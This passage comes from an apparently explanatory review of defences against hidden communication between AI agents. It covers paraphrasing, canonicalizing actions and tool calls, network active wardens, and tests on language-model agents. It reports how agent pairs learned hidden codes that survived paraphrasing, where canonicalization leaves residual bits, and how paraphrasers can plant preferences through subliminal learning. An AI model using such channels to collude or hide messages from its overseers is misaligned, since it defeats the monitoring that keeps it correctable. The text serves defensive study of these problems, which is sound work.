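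These figures can be roughly compared with the earlier limit of 3 bits per kilobyte. Fano's inequality, which converts a rate of correct guesses into a minimum amount of information, gives at least 0.8 bits per update at 75% accuracy and 1.3 bits at 87.5%. The updates were a little over 100 characters long, so that is roughly 7 to 11 bits per kilobyte. Sixteen checks per game are too few for a precise figure, and the two studies used different paraphrasers and tasks. Still, agents that had time to adapt got well over twice as much information through paraphrasing as the programs Roger and Greenblatt wrote in advance.

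The researchers didn't establish what carried the signal. The sender could have used its choice of which facts to mention. The report contained three facts besides the promise of further updates, and there are seven ways to mention at least one of them, enough to distinguish four connections. The paraphraser's errors could also have helped. In these three games, it described available or waiting logs as under review 74 times. If it did so more often for some of the sender's wordings than for others, the receiver could have learned from the difference.

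### What a fair test requires

A test of paraphrasing has to let the agents adapt. In Dineen and colleagues' first test, the receiver got no feedback on the new wording, and paraphrasing looked much more effective than it did after 60 rounds of practice. An overseer who ran only the first test would conclude that paraphrasing removed most of the signal.

The rewrites also have to keep the meaning. A paraphraser that replaced every message with the same sentence would remove every signal, but also the messages' intended content. Smaller changes in meaning can distort the result by destroying a code that a faithful rewrite would have preserved, or by adding differences that the receiver can learn to read.

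The test with rewriting throughout met the first condition but not the second. Only ten of its 48 final checks involved faithful updates and rewrites. The receiver got nine of these ten right with its history and two without it. But it also got six right when a standard sentence replaced the rewrites, and that difference is too small to prove that the signal came through the faithful rewrites. The receiver had also learned from earlier rewrites that may have changed the facts.

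### Who should do the rewriting?

Roger and Greenblatt recommend paraphrasing with a trusted model that is too weak to read the hidden message and preserve it. Paraphrasing becomes harder as the gap between this model and the one that wrote the text grows, because the paraphraser also has to understand the text. In a computer program, the order of two commands may carry a hidden bit, but a weak model may not know whether it can safely swap them. It may suspect an unusual example or a large prime number but be unable to supply another that works as well. Many agent outputs, such as a chess move or a choice of tool, have no wording to change.

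In the loan experiment, the paraphraser was the base model from which the researchers had trained the sender. In the security experiment, it was another copy of the model that played both agents. A related paraphraser could pass on a signal because it recognises the code. That probably isn't what happened with Sol, since a fresh copy of Sol decoded the updates no better than chance. But a paraphraser can preserve a code without recognising it if different wordings lead to rewrites that differ in a consistent way. This may be more likely when the paraphraser shares the sender's habits. Dineen and colleagues didn't repeat the games with a paraphraser from another company, which would have helped test this.

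Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that switching to a different paraphrasing model sometimes removed more of a hidden signal and sometimes less. They also found that telling the paraphraser what kind of signal to remove got rid of far more of it, but an overseer can do this only after working out or guessing where the signal is.

A paraphraser can also add a signal of its own. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a small model that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded rewrites that another model judged unfaithful, then trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining rewrites. This copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases by a model without the preference. The effect was still 18 points when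 the original sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

This is the subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues found in lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced it in a different model, using paraphrases and a preference for tigers. That study and the one by Gisler and colleagues both trained the student on the paraphrases, so neither shows that a receiver would pick up anything just by reading them. The risk arises when a company later trains a model on the rewritten transcripts. Gisler and colleagues tested only copies of one model, so it isn't known whether a paraphraser from another model family would avoid the problem.

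Anwar and colleagues used paraphrasing to expose the signal instead of erasing it. They trained a small model to rewrite the coin reasoning that contained four code words, and rewarded it for closing the gap between the receiver and the sentinel without changing the receiver's answers. The rewrites became much more useful to the sentinel and stayed useful to the receiver, so the gap almost disappeared. That would help an overseer who wants to read a model's reasoning. But between Northstar and Harbor, the same paraphraser would put the confidential finding into plain words.

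## Can actions be put in a standard form that leaves no room for a signal?

Paraphrasing can't remove a signal from the choice of a chess move, so the overseer can only disturb it by playing a different move. In canonicalization, the overseer plays one fixed move from each set of equivalent moves, whichever of them the agent chooses.

### Stepping in before the move

An overseer can rewrite a status update before delivering it, but a chess move takes effect as soon as the player makes it. Kim and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can remove a watermark from a game afterwards. Competitive games don't usually let players take moves back, opponents and observers can record every move, and the result normally counts as soon as the game ends. The same reasons apply to any other signal in the moves, so an overseer can change at most the move the agent is about to make.

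If the overseer edits the log after the agent acts, only the record changes, because the receiver has already seen the action. The agent therefore has to propose its moves instead of making them, and the overseer decides what to play. The same applies to payments, emails and requests to outside websites.

### Four equal moves

Canonicalization groups the available actions into equivalence classes of actions that serve the same purpose in the current situation. The overseer picks one representative of each class and plays it whenever the agent proposes any member of that class.

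Suppose four moves are equally good. A sender who chooses freely among them can convey log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the overseer always plays the move whose notation comes first alphabetically, the receiver sees the same move whatever the sender proposed, and learns nothing.

Now suppose the player has four more good moves. The first four trade queens, while the new four keep them on the board. The two groups lead to different kinds of game, so the overseer treats them as separate classes. A free choice among all eight moves can carry 3 bits. After canonicalization, the receiver can still see whether the player traded queens, so 1 bit remains.

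In general, let M be the payload, A the proposed action and c(A) the representative of its class. Then

I(M; c(A)) ≤ H(c(A)) ≤ log₂ K

where K is the number of classes from which the agent may choose. With two acceptable classes at every turn, a 40-move game could still carry 40 bits. The FCC's preset bids left a similar remainder, because bidders could still choose among nine amounts. Om Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, shows that this remainder is usable: agents that can choose freely among K acceptable alternatives can convey log₂ K bits unless a fixed rule breaks the tie. In the chess example, the rule could be to trade queens whenever the two groups are equally good, but then the overseer has taken over the decision.

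The overseer itself must also list the members of each class, because an agent that supplied the list could leave out some moves and so control which one came first.

### Choosing at random within the class

The overseer can instead pick a random member of the class. Each of the four moves then comes up a quarter of the time, whichever one the sender proposed, so the receiver again learns only the class.

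Choosing the representative at random makes the player less predictable, because an opponent who knows which representative the overseer always plays can prepare for it. In poker, a fixed representative would remove the random mixture of actions that a good strategy needs, so the overseer would have to draw actions with the probabilities that the strategy assigns to them.

A fixed rule is easier to check than private random draws, since anyone who knows the classes can confirm that the overseer followed it. With private draws, the overseer could send a signal of its own and nobody could tell from a single move. Tailor's remedy is to take the random numbers from a public source and tie them to the preceding transcript, so that others can verify each draw. The agent must also have only one attempt. If it could withdraw a proposal and try again, it would get the move it wanted after four attempts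 on average.

### A transcript in standard form

The same two methods work for an agent's tool calls and messages. Suppose that an agent searches a database, reads ten files and writes a status update:

| What the agent can choose | Most it can carry | Standard form | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of three named arguments in a call | 2.6 bits | Alphabetical order | Nothing |
| Whether to request 10, 20, 25 or 50 results | 2 bits | Always 25 | Nothing |
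| The order in which it reads the ten files | 21.8 bits | Alphabetical order | Nothing, if it must read all ten |
| One of four delays before a call | 2 bits | Release at a fixed pace | Whether it makes the call |
| The wording of the update | Depends on the length | A fixed template | The contents of any fields it fills in |

A fixed order works only for calls that don't depend on each other. If the agent opens the second file because of something it found in the first, sorting the calls could break the task. Names and fields need a standard form too. In Tailor's example, an agent can name the same action "report" or "notify" and list its three fields in any order. The standard form allows only one name and one order.

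Northstar could have used a template without losing anything, because the public report in *Despite Instructions* was the same every round and a simple program could have written the summary. The test that replaced every update with one standard sentence in effect imposed such a template, and the receiver's performance fell to roughly chance. Most reports vary, so their templates need fields. An agent that fills in three yes-or-no fields can convey up to three bits if it is willing to enter false answers. Having a program fill in the fields from the report instead would prevent this.

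Timing is harder to standardise without annoying users. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter that all of an agent's outgoing messages must pass through. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it but delayed them. Metere accepts that one bit always remains in the choice of whether to send a message. *AgenticOS* would also control the pace of outgoing messages and pad them to hide differences in size.

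### Active wardens on the internet

Network engineers worked on this problem long before language-model agents existed. Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet starts with a header containing fields such as addresses and an identification number. Some fields contain padding bits that do nothing, so a sender can hide data there without affecting delivery.

Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built a program that rewrites packets as they pass through a firewall. Lewandowski, Lucena and Chapin (2007) explain in *Analyzing Network-Aware Active Wardens in IPv6* that such a warden alters all traffic as if it carried hidden data. For example, it sets padding bits to zero without first having to detect a hidden message.

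Fisk and colleagues introduced minimal requisite fidelity to decide how much a warden may change. It is a level of accuracy good enough for ordinary users but too low for the hidden message to survive. For photographs, which they call unstructured carriers, this level depends on what people can see. For packets, which are structured carriers, a published specification defines what each field does, so the warden can work out which changes are harmless.

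Metere's image filter shows why the level is harder to set for pictures. It rounds each colour value to one of 64 levels, which changes no value by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. This destroyed messages hidden in the two lowest binary digits of the colour values. A message in the third digit would survive, and removing that digit too would double the largest change to a colour value.

Traffic normalizers do similar work to remove ambiguities that attackers use to evade intrusion detectors. According to Lantern, which makes software for getting round internet censorship, a normalizer described in 2001 could remove more than 70 such ambiguities. Among other things, it scrambled each packet's identification number with a cipher, which is close to making a random choice within a class. The scrambled number works just as well because it only has to tell packets apart.

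It is less clear how much these wardens can remove. Los Alamos National Laboratory said on a 2001 project page that a warden could completely eliminate "any" hidden channel in structured carriers, but the published paper claims this only for "certain" channels. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that the early wardens kept no record of previous packets and had no information about the network's layout. They could clear fields that had no function but needed more care with the rest.

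The hop limit is one such field. Each router reduces it by one and discards the packet when it reaches zero, which stops lost packets from circulating forever. A sender can hide data in the starting value. If a warden reset every packet's hop limit to the same low value, some packets would expire before they arrived, while a high value would let lost packets circulate for longer. Lewandowski and colleagues' warden can use the layout of the network it protects to give an incoming packet just enough hops to reach its destination.

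Their warden also checks lists of addresses that a packet is supposed to travel through. A sender can replace each 128-bit address with hidden data. Valid addresses on these lists start with the same three bits, so checking those bits catches at least 87.5% of random data. Two wardens, one at each end, can limit the sender to the addresses of real routers. The sender can still choose their order, so with 16 routers each entry can carry 4 bits instead of 128. The warden can't treat all routes as the same because the route may matter, as with the choice of whether to trade queens.

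The checks made a packet's round trip about 3% longer. Xing, Kang and Chen say in *NetWarden* that all existing defences against hidden network channels reduced performance, which discouraged their use on fast networks. Their own design temporarily speeds up connections to make up for the delay.

### Who decides that two moves are equal?

No specification lists which chess moves are equivalent, so an overseer has to evaluate the moves to group them. It needs to be about as strong as the player to do this well.

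A weaker overseer can make two kinds of mistake. If it sorts four equal moves into two pairs, the choice between the pairs can still carry one bit. If it treats a good move and a bad one as equal, it may play the bad one. The chess watermark also replaces moves with slightly worse ones, so it gives a rough idea of how much this second mistake would weaken play. Stockfish became clearly weaker only when the watermark could lose about 13 centipawns per move. A weak overseer's mistakes could be far larger, because it might see no difference between a quiet move and one that wins by force ten moves later.

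An overseer as strong as the player could play the game itself. Canonicalization is more useful where comparing actions is easier than finding them. For example, a simple program can check whether two orderings of the same arguments are equivalent, even if it couldn't have worked out what to search for.

The overseer can't avoid the problem by using the agent's own evaluations. A sender could rate its chosen move slightly above the other three, which would put that move in a class of its own. For a similar reason, a cheat who picks at random from a watermarked engine's top moves doesn't remove the watermark.

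Small differences in value cause another difficulty. Suppose the overseer counts moves as equal if they are within one centipawn of each other. Moves worth 30 and 31 then count as equal, as do moves worth 31 and 32, but moves worth 30 and 32 don't, so the moves can't be sorted into classes. Fixed bands, such as 30 to 34 and 35 to 39, solve this but put 34 and 35 in different classes. The agent can still send a bit if it may choose from either band, but if the overseer always plays from the higher band, the agent's proposals no longer affect the game.

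### Adding noise instead

An overseer that can't compare moves can still replace some of them at random. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, four of them equally good, and the overseer replaces one move in ten with a random legal one. With an ideal error-correcting code, the receiver would still get about 1.7 of the 2 bits per move. In a 40-move game, about four of the player's moves would be random, and any of them could lose the game. An overseer that could identify the four good moves could instead choose among them at random, which would remove both bits without weakening the player.

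Experiments with trained agents support the same conclusion. In Cartpole and Pong, noise strong enough to garble the images also ruined the play. The maze agents' signals survived even when most of their moves were random. Fisk and colleagues warn that noise in packets can break the open communication. For example, a random change to an address could send the packet to the wrong computer.

Noise is more effective against a sender and receiver who share no secret key. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, show that the number of errors needed to derail such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. If the cover becomes 100 times longer, about ten times as many errors are enough, so the overseer needs to spoil a smaller share of it. But Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that secret messages can survive some tampering, such as when censors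 deleted innocent-looking sentences at random.

### Tests with language models

Tailor ran the main test of a standard form on language-model agents, using two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A decoder tried to work out a hidden state from the agents' messages. Its advantage is the number of percentage points by which it beat the best blind guess:

| Treatment of messages | Decoder's advantage | Tasks completed exactly | Usefulness, from 0 to 1 |
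|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 62.5% | 0.705 |
| Checked afterwards but not blocked | 31.5 | 62.5% | 0.705 |
| Paraphrased | 24.1 | 59.7% | 0.704 |
| Cleaned up | 18.1 | 74.8% | 0.800 |
| Fixed format required | 0 | 83.3% | 0.900 |

The fixed format removed everything the decoder could find. It also raised the agents' usefulness scores, partly because correct formatting counts toward the score. The agents also completed more tasks, which suggests that the format helped with the work too.

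The zero result does not hold for every task. In tests on six kinds of task, the decoder's advantage was 2 points for summaries and 4 for joint decisions, but 13 for using tools and 35 each for planning and negotiation. Tailor attributes the high figures to the large number of acceptable plans in such tasks.

Tailor's full system also rejects any message that comes without a proof that it follows the agreed rules. A turn typically took 27.5 seconds when every message carried a proof. When about one message in six carried one, turns without a proof took less than a thousandth of a second.

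Standardising only suspicious messages works badly. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, hid 104 messages in the choice of synonyms in two language models' answers. Rewriting every answer prevented full recovery of 103 of the messages. Rewriting only the answers flagged by a detector with a low false-alarm rate prevented full recovery of just one. A more sensitive detector gave better protection but led to changes in 35 of 104 innocent answers. Fisk and colleagues avoided this trade-off by treating all traffic alike.

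The successful rewriter was deterministic, so it always turned the same text into the same result. Canonicalization also requires different texts with the same meaning to give the same result. The figure of 103 counts messages that the receiver could no longer recover in full, so parts of some may have got through. Dimgba and Williams also tried random rewriting, but it gave no lasting advantage in a four-round trial on 48 answers.

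Metere tested the filter with programs that hid random bits in prepared messages, not with language-model agents. Sorting the fields of structured messages removed all the information hidden in their order. With every filter switched on, no measurable hidden information survived in text, even in the choice of synonyms. But the filter relies on a fixed list of synonyms, so it doesn't cover words that aren't on the list, and by default it reported synonym codes without blocking them.

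The standard form that Tailor tested covered argument order, alternative names, the order of tool calls and timing, but the results do not show how much each rule contributed. The controls in *AgenticOS* are only a proposal. None of these studies had an overseer replace an agent's moves or tool calls with random equivalents.

They also did not let agents try to form a new code under the standard form. Pairs of Sol formed one when a paraphraser rewrote every update. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) reports that network senders already adapt to fixed filters, and it studies wardens that change their rules in response. Tailor did use a search program that tuned ready-made codes against the full system, and the decoder's advantage stayed at or below 5 points. Once the rules had closed the formatting channels, the search quickly shifted to the choice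 of plan and the details of tool arguments.
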